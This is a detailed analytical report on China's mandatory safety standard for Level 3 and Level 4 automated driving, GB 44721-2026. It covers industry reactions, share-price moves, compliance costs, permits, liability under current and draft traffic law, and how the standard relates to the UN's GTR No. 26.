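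Pony.ai's truck business suggests that cost affects the timing of driverless trucks more than the standard does. He Xing, who runs the business, told Yin and Gong in an interview published on 7 August that the time for driverless trucks had come. He said the technology on individual trucks was already very good two or three years ago, but a Level 4 truck cost too much to build. The company calculates that a convoy of one lead truck and four driverless ones now costs 29% less per kilometre than ordinary haulage, and that driverless light trucks save 40% to 50%. Its new heavy trucks still need permits for road tests, demonstration operation and commercial service, in that order.

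BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, blamed regulators for the wait, telling shareholders that the company's Level 3 and Level 4 systems were ready to launch once approved. Internet Info Agency's *BYD's Wang Chuanfu Reveals L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Plans* (2026) reported his remarks a week before the June draft appeared. His claim is hard to check while nobody can buy the systems.

Low demand may be the bigger obstacle for Level 3, even if the standard makes it safer. Internet Info Agency's *L3 Autonomous Driving Gains Policy Boost but Faces High Costs, Poor Experience* (2026) argued on 30 June that makers tune their Level 3 systems so cautiously that they often hand back control or brake unnecessarily, while a good Level 2 system works on more roads. A driver who has relaxed also struggles to grasp the traffic situation within a few seconds. The agency reported that some carmaker executives would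 rather skip Level 3, and it advised ordinary buyers to stay with Level 2 for now.

It is too early to tell which judgments of the standard are right, because as of December 2026 it is not yet in force. The permits that companies won in the autumn, such as XPeng's for Guangzhou, came from cities and did not depend on the standard. A fairer test will be how many Level 3 models MIIT approves in the 18 months after July 2027, compared with the two approved in the first 18 months of the pilot.

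Several commentators also expect the standard to help exports. Kevin Li (2026), in *China's Mandatory L3/L4 Standard for Autonomous Driving*, a report sold by the market-research firm Counterpoint, suggests that China's requirements are stricter than the UN's and could therefore help other countries to recognise Chinese approvals. Each country still decides whether to recognise them. In July 中国证券报 (2026) pointed out that states will adapt even the UN regulation to their own laws, and that rules on liability, insurance and enforcement will delay commercial use. Exporters can more realistically hope to reuse the evidence they gathered for Chinese approval. Brake tests from China remain valid in Germany, but evidence about handling electric bicycles on Chinese roads includes little about driving alongside German motorists at 200 km/h.

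### What investors thought

Shares in companies linked to automated driving jumped on 5 August, the first trading day after the announcement. The table shows closing prices in mainland China and morning prices in Hong Kong, as reported in Yicai's *高阶自动驾驶强制性国标发布！* (2026), 财闻's *自动驾驶系统安全国标正式发布* (2026) and National Business Daily's *自动驾驶，强制国标正式落地！* (2026).

| Share or fund | Business | Rise on 5 August |
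|---|---|---|
| Wanji Technology | Lidar and road-toll equipment | 20%, the daily limit |
| Zhejiang Shibao, Hong Kong | Steering systems | 12.2% by late morning |
| Minieye, Hong Kong | Driver-assistance systems | 9.9% by late morning |
| Hesai, Hong Kong | Lidar | 3.4% by late morning |
| Baidu, Hong Kong | Search, AI and robotaxis | 1.5% at 10:37 |
| Fund of new-energy-vehicle shares | | 1.5% at 10:37 |
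| Fund of Hong Kong technology shares | | 1.0% at 10:37 |

Baidu has one of the largest robotaxi fleets in China, but its shares beat the technology fund by only about half a percentage point. Robotaxis are a small part of its business, so even good news about them would barely move its shares. Zhejiang Shibao's rise is easier to explain, since Level 3 cars need backup steering, which the company could supply.

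Other gains look like speculation on the smart-driving theme. Leierwei, which mainly makes train parts, rose more than 12%, according to 中金在线's *政策靴子落地！* (2026). The next day, 金融界's *A股智能驾驶板块多股涨停，自动驾驶强制国标明年实施，高阶智驾发展迎来拐点* (2026) listed Cuiwei, best known for its Beijing department stores, among the smart-driving shares that had risen by the daily limit.

The share gains may also have had other causes. The 21st Century Business Herald (2026) reported that all three main mainland indices climbed during the day on 5 August, and that turnover in Shanghai and Shenzhen rose by 446 billion yuan, or about a fifth, to 2.66 trillion. The Hong Kong shares were already rising before the announcement. On the same day, the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers launched a joint council for the automated-driving industry, which 金融界 named as a second reason for the gains. Investors had known the proposed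 start date since February, so they learned little from the announcement except that the standard had passed.

Brokers were optimistic about the standard. 金融界 quoted Huajin Securities as saying that Level 3 and Level 4 now had a legal basis and that advanced driver assistance had reached a turning point. Huajin had said almost the same in *技术路线逐渐清晰，高阶智驾迎来拐点* (Huajin Securities, 2026), dated 2 April, when only the first draft of the standard existed. 财闻's *高阶自动驾驶强制国标落地* (2026) reported that China Securities called 2026 the watershed between competition over features and commercial use under settled rules. Neither broker, as quoted, estimated what compliance would cost.

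### Weaker companies and the cost of compliance

Gu told Xiao and Ge that the standard will force carmakers to improve their technology and lead to "survival of the fittest". Pony.ai expects resources to move to leading companies with complete testing systems, and presumably considers itself one of them. Hu Chuan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who has less to gain, told Yu and Qiu that the threshold for entry will rise.

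According to Ian, Jiang Han said in June that he expected the draft to raise spending on backup systems, more powerful chips and safety documentation, and economies of scale to reduce these costs over time. Chips and backup steering units get cheaper for everyone as total production grows, because small carmakers can buy from the same suppliers as large ones. But a safety case costs about the same whether a maker sells 5,000 cars or 300,000, so its cost per car is much lower for makers that sell more.

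There are few public figures on the cost of compliance. Changan, whose Deepal brand has one of the two Level 3 approvals, says its next Level 3 system will add no more than 30,000 yuan to the price of a car, according to Internet Info Agency. That includes sensors and computers the company might have fitted anyway, so it is at most a rough ceiling on what compliance adds.

A hypothetical example shows how much a maker's size could matter. Suppose the safety case, tests and safety team cost 60 million yuan per model, including 40 million for work on the driving system. If a supplier does that work once and splits the cost equally among eight models from different makers, the cost per model falls to 25 million yuan.

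| Cars sold over the model's life | Cost per car if the maker does everything | Cost per car with a shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan |
| 50,000 | 1,200 yuan | 500 yuan |
| 300,000 | 200 yuan | About 80 yuan |

A small maker working alone would spend 40% of Changan's 30,000 yuan on proof of safety. With a shared supplier it would spend a sixth, a heavy expense but perhaps a manageable one. If these proportions are roughly right, the standard will concentrate the supply of driving systems more than car manufacturing. That would benefit Momenta and Huawei more than carmakers that develop their own systems. Chery's decision to work with Huawei's subsidiary Yinwang fits this pattern, though a single partnership is weak evidence.

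Carmakers that rely only on cameras may face extra costs. Kevin Li concludes that the standard's fault-tolerance and detection-range requirements favour cars that combine several kinds of sensor. Cui Dongshu told the Economic Observer that the standard does not require any particular sensor technology. Both can be right, because a rule may allow every design and still be cheaper to meet with some. XPeng, which in June denied the rumour of a lidar requirement, has the most to lose if Li is right.

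Large companies may also have had more say in the rules. The column 汽车显微镜 reported that BYD, NIO, JAC, Geely and Changan led the drafting of individual chapters. The column is not a reliable source, but the official record of the 2024 version also lists mostly large companies.

Stronger companies were pulling ahead of weaker ones regardless of the standard. In April the Boston Consulting Group had already found, in *中国无人驾驶出租车上路* (2026), that the leading robotaxi companies were close to operating at scale and that makers of Level 2 systems faced marked barriers to joining them. The standard can't have caused that, and no company has yet been refused approval under it. So far there are also signs of companies entering the market, such as Zhuoyu's new commercial-vehicle brand in October.

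Carmakers that can't afford Level 3 can also fall back on Level 2 systems, which are in more than 70% of new passenger cars in China, according to CCTIME's *强制国标落地，高阶自动驾驶驶入规范化发展新阶段* (2026).

### Marketing, and customers as test subjects

Jiang said in June that the era of winning market share through vague marketing had ended. In August, Cui told the Economic Observer that the industry was moving from concept marketing to strict safety supervision, and Xiao and Ge told the newspaper that the standard would curb carmakers' practice of treating consumers as test subjects.

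According to IT之家's *比亚迪何志奇谈我国L3/L4自动驾驶系统安全强制性国标发布* (2026), He Zhiqi of BYD wrote in a post on 5 August that the core of the standard is a clear line between "assisted" and "automated". The system must tell users who is driving and when to take over, and the company must state the limits of responsibility on its website and in the car. He thought that blurred lines had confused users and let some companies rely on publicity. Clear rules therefore protect both users and serious developers, in his view, but he did not predict faster deployment.

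His description of the standard is a little generous, because MIIT's summary does not mention a statement of who is responsible for a crash.

But BYD would benefit from such a statement, because it already promises to pay for some crashes and its competitors would have to explain why they don't. In May BYD (2026) promised to cover damage from crashes that happen while its city driver assistance is on. Yinwang made a similar offer less than a month later, but the rest of the industry kept quiet, according to Gasgoo's *Two Companies Underwrite Risk, Industry Stays Silent*. BYD is less well placed to complain about publicity, because it sells its Level 2 system under the name God's Eye and publicly compares it with the new Level 2 standard. BYD, which helped to draft that standard, says that every model with God's Eye exceeds its minimum. Monika, in *BYD gains safety-management certification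 ahead of China’s mandatory L2 standard*, noted that this remains a company claim.

The standard doesn't apply to Level 2 cars, which carry the unofficial "L2+" and "L2++" labels that CCTIME complains about, and this weakens the marketing argument. The vague marketing Jiang describes may well be ending, but mostly because of other rules on advertising.

Cui's point about test subjects is better founded. A company that needs a safety case and independent tests before launch can no longer release an unfinished system and wait for customers to find the faults. It will still learn from customers' cars afterwards, for example if they brake for a shadow that nobody had thought of, but those customers are helping to improve a tested product. They would be test subjects if the company had launched the system without ever driving it under bridges.

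### Li Jun's four problems

Li Jun supports the standard but told Yu and Qiu that it points to four core problems the industry must still solve. He expects companies to compete over the solutions.

The safety of cars already on the road is hard to measure, because a system's error rate depends on when drivers use it as well as how well it works. Suppose a system brakes needlessly ten times per 1,000 hours in rain and once per 1,000 hours in dry weather. If a fifth of its hours are in rain, the overall rate is 2.8 per 1,000 hours. If customers then come to distrust it in the wet and only 5% of its hours are in rain, the rate drops by almost half, to 1.45, although the system hasn't improved. A regulator who compares two carmakers by their overall rates could easily reward the one whose customers use the system less in rain. To compare them fairly, the regulator would need separate figures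 for each kind of road and weather, and both companies would have to define "needless braking" in the same way.

Li also asked how anyone can verify an AI system from perception to decision. Engineers who retrain a model to ignore the shadows of bridges may also teach it to ignore dark lorries. They can't detect this by reading the model's numbers, so they have to think to test it on lorries again. The advisory drafts on AI in vehicles that China published in November show that the authorities are still working on this problem.

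His third problem is how to prove that ordinary people can accept the risk that remains. A million cars that each drive themselves 10,000 km a year would cover 10 billion km. If competent, attentive drivers had one fatal crash per 150 million km, they would have about 67 over that distance. An automated system with one per 200 million km would have 50, and would comfortably pass the standard's comparison. But all 50 would involve the same company's software, and some would be crashes that no attentive driver would have had. The standard sets how safe a system must be for approval, but meeting it would not show that the public accepts the remaining risk.

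The last problem is hazards that nobody has foreseen. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of events seen so far. If a carmaker has logged 10,000 unusual events and 60 kinds have occurred only once, about 0.6% of future unusual events will be of a new kind. A fleet that meets 1,000 unusual events a day should then expect about six of a new kind daily. If that share falls month after month, the company has evidence that fewer unforeseen hazards remain.

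The estimate holds only while the cars drive on similar roads, so opening the system to mountain roads would raise it again. Each company also sees only the unexpected hazards its own cars meet. If MIIT's planned standard on safety-event data leads carmakers to share what they find, a company could learn about a hazard such as a mattress on the expressway before its cars encounter one.

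## What the standard opens to commercial use, and what other law must still settle

A company may need three separate permissions before it can earn money from automated driving in China: to make and sell the vehicle, to use automated driving on public roads, and to charge passengers or freight customers. GB 44721-2026 directly governs only the first.

News reports often merge different kinds of permits. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) covers two very different ones under one headline. XPeng's permit lets its robotaxis carry paying passengers in Guangzhou on a trial basis, while Volkswagen's joint venture in Anhui may test Level 3 cars on roads in Hefei. Neither permit allows the company to sell an automated car to the public.

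### Three permissions

| Permission | Who grants it now | What the standard changes |
|---|---|---|
| Make and sell the vehicle | MIIT, through type approval | New Level 3 and Level 4 models must meet it from 1 July 2027 |
| Use automated driving on public roads | MIIT and three other ministries, in the national pilot; city authorities, for tests and trials | Nothing directly |
| Charge for the service | Mostly city transport authorities | Nothing directly, though a city may insist on an approved vehicle |

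A private Level 3 car needs the first two permissions, and a robotaxi needs all three. Under Xiamen's draft rules, a company would deal with a different bureau for each. The city's industry bureau (厦门市工信局) would check whether MIIT has approved the vehicle, the traffic police would issue temporary plates for tests, and the transport bureau would handle trial commercial services. Meeting the national standard helps with the industry bureau, but the company would still have to satisfy the traffic police and the transport bureau.

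Rules on charging fares are changing city by city. Shanghai adopted a new taxi ordinance on 20 November 2026. An October draft included an article promoting automated taxis. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, it is not yet clear whether the final text kept that article, and the ordinance should not be taken as a general licence for driverless taxis.

The largest gap is in the second permission. The current Road Traffic Safety Law has no rules for automated driving, and a draft revision of August 2026 is the first attempt to address the subject in national law (Sixth Tone, *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*). Beijing, Shenzhen and Chongqing have passed local legislation, but it applies only within each city. So even if MIIT approved a Level 3 car for every expressway in the country, no national law would yet give its owner a general right to switch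 the system on.

MLex's *China proposes road-safety framework for autonomous vehicles in law revamp* (2026) says the draft law should help remove legal barriers to the commercial use of Level 3 and above. Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes the draft as the nationwide framework that large-scale deployment requires. If they are right, Gu Jianmin of Valeo was premature in August when he credited the safety standard with removing the barriers to legal use.

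### The approvals so far

MIIT approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, both with tight limits. According to *Automated driving global code greenlit* (Ma, 2026), the Changan saloon may drive itself in a single lane at up to 50 km/h, in congested traffic on specific expressways in Chongqing. The model from Arcfox, a BAIC brand, may do so at up to 80 km/h on designated highways in Beijing.

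These approvals are weak evidence of how MIIT would judge a system that drives at full expressway speed. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 111 metres from 120 km/h. The June draft of the standard required Level 3 systems to be able to change lanes, but the Changan is approved only for single-lane driving. The car may be able to do more than its permit allows. If it can't, and the final text keeps that requirement, Changan has until 1 July 2028 to add lane changing or stop making the car with Level 3.

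Ten months later, the list of approvals had apparently not grown. At a conference in October 2026, the head of MIIT's equipment department named only Changan and BAIC as holders of conditional approvals and said a second batch of pilots was under way, according to 通信世界's *L3自动驾驶第二批准入试点进行中* (2026). The ministry next plans to monitor vehicles in use more closely. The magazine interprets "conditional" to mean that an approval continues to depend on this monitoring and on later evaluation.

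An approved car in the pilot is also not an ordinary consumer product. Duan, Wang and colleagues conclude that the "user" that applies with the carmaker must be fully capable of operating and servicing automated vehicles. A taxi or rental company might meet that requirement, but a family could not.

Most of the other news about Level 3 concerns test permits. Volkswagen's joint venture was already collecting data on Hefei's roads when it announced its licence on 26 October. BYD announced on 2 December that it had permission to test at up to 120 km/h and had put several Denza N9 SUVs on the road, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). BYD has had permission for Level 3 tests on expressways since July 2023, so more than three years of testing have not yet led to a Level 3 car that customers can buy.

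Companies disagree about when that will change. Jin Yuzhi of Huawei outlined plans for low-speed Level 4 pilots in cities in 2026 and large-scale commercial use of Level 3 in 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Huawei outlines Level 3-to-Level 4 autonomy rollout with 2026 low-speed pilots*. BYD's senior vice-president Yang Dongsheng said in October that commercial Level 3 could arrive in 2028, and more advanced automation a year or two later.

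Yang's date seems more realistic. Large-scale use in 2027 would require MIIT to approve many more models within a year, and private owners would need permission to use them outside the pilot. BYD says its technology is ready and would gain from an early launch, so it has little reason to name a late date unless it expects the permissions to take that long.

### Does responsibility move to the carmaker?

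Li Jun says that responsibility moves from the driver to the carmaker, which is right about the duty to prove before sale that the system is safe. The standard does not settle whether a Level 3 driver can be fined, made to pay compensation or prosecuted, though his claim may lead people to think the driver no longer has to worry about these.

Ji Xuehong, who heads a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, was more cautious. He told National Business Daily, in *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026), that responsibility will gradually extend from the driver alone to carmakers and the suppliers of driving systems. On this view, the driver remains one of several parties that may be held responsible for a crash.

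In February, the Supreme People's Court confirmed that drivers remain liable at Level 2, in a guiding case about a drunk driver in the passenger seat, according to Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). The case does not settle who is driving at Level 3.

#### The court opinion of 7 September

The Supreme People's Court gave courts some guidance on 7 September 2026, in an opinion on disputes involving AI. Article 11 covers crashes. Courts are to decide compensation under the existing Civil Code and Road Traffic Safety Law. If a vehicle defect caused the crash, the victim can claim from the producer or seller.

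The opinion also lets victims claim from both the driver and the company when a defect and a driver's mistake together cause a crash. But this passage covers only cars with driver assistance. The Civil Code article it relies on is general, so a court could also apply it to a Level 3 crash, but the opinion doesn't require this. The Supreme People's Court said it had deliberately left questions open where there was no consensus yet, and would return to them with more experience.

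A victim who claims that a car was defective has trouble proving it, because the carmaker holds the data. Ji argues that whoever has more information should bear more of the burden of proof. The court didn't go that far, but it confirmed that judges may order producers, sellers and operators to hand over true and complete records.

The standard could influence these cases through the definition of a defect. Under China's Product Quality Law, a product that fails a mandatory safety standard is defective. Once GB 44721-2026 applies to a model, a victim could therefore try to show that the car failed one of the standard's requirements, such as stopping clear of traffic. A carmaker will cite its approval as proof that the car was not defective, but a court may still find an unreasonable danger that the inspectors missed.

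#### The draft traffic law

The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would require a car's manufacturer or importer to accept the penalty procedure for traffic violations, such as running a red light, that occur while the automated driving system is active. A company that believes the system had nothing to do with the violation would have to prove it.

This is a real change, but ordinary fines are too small to worry a carmaker. Under the draft, drivers pay 50 to 200 yuan for ordinary violations. If the same range applied to manufacturers, and a faulty update made 20,000 cars misread a speed sign once each, the fines would total at most 4 million yuan. The authorities' power to suspend or prohibit a system that endangers road safety, and to order a recall, would matter far more, because a suspension could affect every car with that system.

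The draft also leaves much to later rules. The Ministry of Public Security would work out with other departments how to handle violations, including what happens to penalty points, since a company has no driving licence. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law revisions* (2026) lists insurance among the draft's subjects, but the draft only makes insurance compulsory and leaves the details to the State Council. The chapter on automated driving has no rule on criminal responsibility or on how a driver and a manufacturer should share compensation.

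The law had not been passed as of 21 November 2026. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress gave the draft its first reading on 25 August, and the public could comment from 28 August to 26 September. Bills in China normally go through three readings, and the published draft leaves the law's start date blank. Carmakers therefore can't assume the law will be in force when the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027.

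### One crash during a takeover request

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself on an expressway when it reaches roadworks where the lane markings are missing. The system issues a takeover request, but the driver has fallen asleep. Six seconds later, with the system still driving, the car hits the back of a slow van and injures the van's driver. After the compulsory insurance pays out, 500,000 yuan of damage is still uncompensated.

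#### Under present law

The police first determine who was responsible for the crash. They have no national rule on automated driving to apply, so they will probably treat the woman in the driver's seat as the driver. Her car hit the van from behind, so they will probably blame her. Her insurance then pays whatever it covers. The van's driver can also claim from the carmaker, but only if a defect in the car caused the crash.

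The outcome of that claim will probably depend on the recorder's data. If the final text keeps the 2024 version's ten-second minimum, the system still had to avoid the van after six seconds. Her lawyer could add that her sleep made no difference, because an awake driver would also have had four seconds left.

The carmaker would reply that the driver had to stay fit to take over, and that an alert driver would have braked in time. That reply is weaker if the recorder shows her eyes had been closed for 40 seconds, because the system's 30-second checks should have detected it.

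A court might find that the car was defective and the driver was also at fault. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, the carmaker and the driver then each pay according to their share of responsibility. If the court puts the carmaker's share at 70%, the company pays 350,000 yuan and the driver or her insurer pays 150,000. If the court can't determine the shares, each side pays 250,000.

#### Under the draft

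| | Present law | Draft law |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the traffic violation | Probably the driver | The manufacturer or importer, unless it proves that the system had nothing to do with it |
| Access to the data | A court can order the company to provide the records | The police can also obtain the system's data for their investigation, and the company must cooperate |
| The remaining 500,000 yuan | The party at fault; the carmaker if the car was defective | The same basic rules |

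Under the draft, the driver would no longer get the ticket, but she might still have to pay part of the compensation after a crash. The draft keeps the rule that the party at fault pays for a crash between motor vehicles, but doesn't specify whether a manufacturer can be the party at fault when its system is driving. A court may find it easier to blame the system once the manufacturer has accepted responsibility for the violation, but the draft doesn't require the court to blame it.

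The gap is even clearer if the car hits a cyclist on a city road and nobody is at fault. The "motor vehicle side" still owes up to 10% of the damage, or up to 50,000 yuan in this example. Neither the present law nor the draft makes clear whether that side is the person sitting in the car or the company whose software was driving it.

#### If the timing changes

Suppose the driver wakes after five seconds, grabs the wheel and swerves into the van. The system is then off, and under the draft the car counts as an ordinary one, so she is responsible for the violation. She could still argue that the system handed over badly, for example by giving her full control before she had looked at the road.

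This rule gives carmakers a reason to design systems that hand control back to the driver early. National Business Daily describes Level 2 systems that switch themselves off a second before a crash and leave the driver in charge. If a Level 3 system did the same, its maker might try to blame the driver for the violation. The technical rules make that harder, because the system has to keep driving during a takeover request and the recorder shows when it stopped. Lawmakers could remove the reason to hand over early by extending the manufacturer's responsibility to the first few seconds after each handover.

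If the crash instead happens after 14 seconds, during the minimal risk manoeuvre, the driver has missed her chance to respond. Ji notes that a carmaker could use its data to prove this, and the share of the compensation the driver must pay would probably rise. Under the draft, the manufacturer would still be responsible for the violation because its system was driving. It would also have to explain why a manoeuvre designed for drivers who don't respond failed to prevent the crash.

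### The 2030 plan and the forecasts

The government wants automated driving to be widely used before these questions are settled. On 10 September 2026, MIIT and eight other agencies issued a plan for the industry up to 2030. By then, they want cars with automated driving functions to be in large-scale use, and highly automated driving on highways, urban expressways and some city streets. They also want such cars to be much safer than human drivers.

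The safety goal can't be compared with the standard's benchmark of a competent and attentive driver until someone defines the human average. The goal sounds stricter, but if "human drivers" means the average driver, a system that just meets the standard may already be much of the way to meeting the goal.

According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the plan also calls for revised rules on vehicle access, road safety, road transport, surveying and insurance. A company can read this as official confirmation that the technical standard alone isn't enough.

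Earlier official targets are a reason for caution. In February 2020, eleven ministries and agencies planned for Level 3 cars to be in large-scale production by 2025. Regulators granted two conditional approvals in December 2025.

| Who and when | Target or forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven ministries and agencies, February 2020 | Level 3 in large-scale production and Level 4 on the market in specific settings by 2025 | Two Level 3 models with conditional approval |
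| Jin Yuzhi of Huawei, undated, probably 2025 or early 2026 | Large-scale commercial Level 3 in 2027 | Second batch of pilots under way |
| Unnamed estimate cited by Sidley, spring 2026 | 500,000 robotaxis in China by 2030 and 1.9 million by 2035 | Three leading companies with more than 1,000 vehicles each |
| Nine agencies, September 2026 | Large-scale use of automated driving by 2030 | Traffic law still a draft |
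| Yang Dongsheng of BYD, October 2026 | Commercial Level 3 possibly in 2028 | BYD testing at up to 120 km/h |

The robotaxi forecast is the hardest to assess, because Sidley credits it only to "one estimate" and gives no method. If China has 10,000 robotaxis at the end of 2026, the fleet would have to multiply by about 2.7 each year to reach 500,000 by the end of 2030. After that, growth of 31% a year would take it to 1.9 million by 2035. The forecast therefore depends mostly on growth from 2027 to 2030, when the law is least settled.

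The forecast also depends on staffing rules. If cities kept requiring one remote officer for every three cars, a round-the-clock service with 500,000 cars would need about 800,000 officers, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for 1,000 cars. The forecast is therefore plausible only if cities allow far more cars per officer. They are unlikely to do so while a network fault can still strand a fleet, as one did in Wuhan.

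Level 3 could spread faster because carmakers already sell millions of cars a year and wouldn't need remote staff or fleet permits. If the traffic law passes in 2027 and the first models approved under the standard follow soon after, large-scale use by 2030 is plausible. If the law doesn't pass until 2029, most owners of approved cars may be able to use Level 3 driving only on a few roads, or not at all.

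### The UN regulation and exports

Chinese carmakers also hope the standard will help them abroad, because its core requirements match Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. China co-led the work on that regulation with the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan.

The Chinese standard and the UN text both require a safety management system, a safety case, several kinds of test and attention to safety after the car is on sale, and both provide for audits of the manufacturer. According to Ma, the Chinese standard adds clearer minimum requirements for each automation level, stronger rules on training and informing users, and standardised test scenarios. A carmaker that has prepared for the UN text has therefore done much of the work for China, but still has to test for local conditions such as electric bicycles. SESEC advised European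 companies to identify the exact differences and estimate the cost of complying with them.

A shared text doesn't give a car approved in China access to other markets. The UN makes vehicle rules under two separate agreements:

- Under the 1998 agreement, countries develop common technical texts, and each then decides how to put them into its own law. They don't have to accept one another's approvals. China and the United States are both members, and GTR No. 26 belongs here.
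- Under the 1958 agreement, members recognise one another's approvals for the regulations they apply. The EU, Britain and Japan are members, but China and the United States are not. UN Regulation No. 185, the companion to GTR No. 26, belongs here.

A Chinese carmaker needs approval from an authority in Europe to sell a Level 3 car in Germany, even if it can reuse some of its evidence from China. German traffic law determines when the owner may use the system, as Chinese law must in China.

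Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, so there is no approval that MIIT's certificate could replace. The states set many of the rules on where automated vehicles may operate. A much bigger obstacle for Chinese companies is the Commerce Department's January 2025 rule, which bars automated driving software from companies under Chinese control or jurisdiction, starting with model year 2027. The department adopted the rule on national-security grounds, so stronger evidence of safety wouldn't help.

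Sidley suggested that a standard in line with international rules may still ease exports and press other governments, especially Washington, to write their own. That is plausible for countries that have no rules yet and could accept Chinese evidence to save work. Sun Hang, one of the drafters, went further, telling Ma that China's complex city traffic is an unrivalled testing ground and that systems proven there should adapt well to other countries.

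Sun's argument holds for some skills, such as predicting what a crowd of cyclists will do, but it is weaker for local rules and habits. In Britain and Japan, for example, cars drive on the left, so a system that learned on Chinese roads would have to look for oncoming traffic on the other side when it turns. The carmaker would have to repeat many of its junction tests, however difficult the Chinese ones were.

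The common text may soon change too. On 18 November 2026, China, the EU, the United States and four other countries asked the UN forum for permission to prepare amendments to GTR No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They aim to have the first drafts ready by January 2028 and the last by January 2029. A carmaker that designs one system for China and Europe in 2027 should leave room for changes, because Europe could adopt the amendments before China revises its standard.
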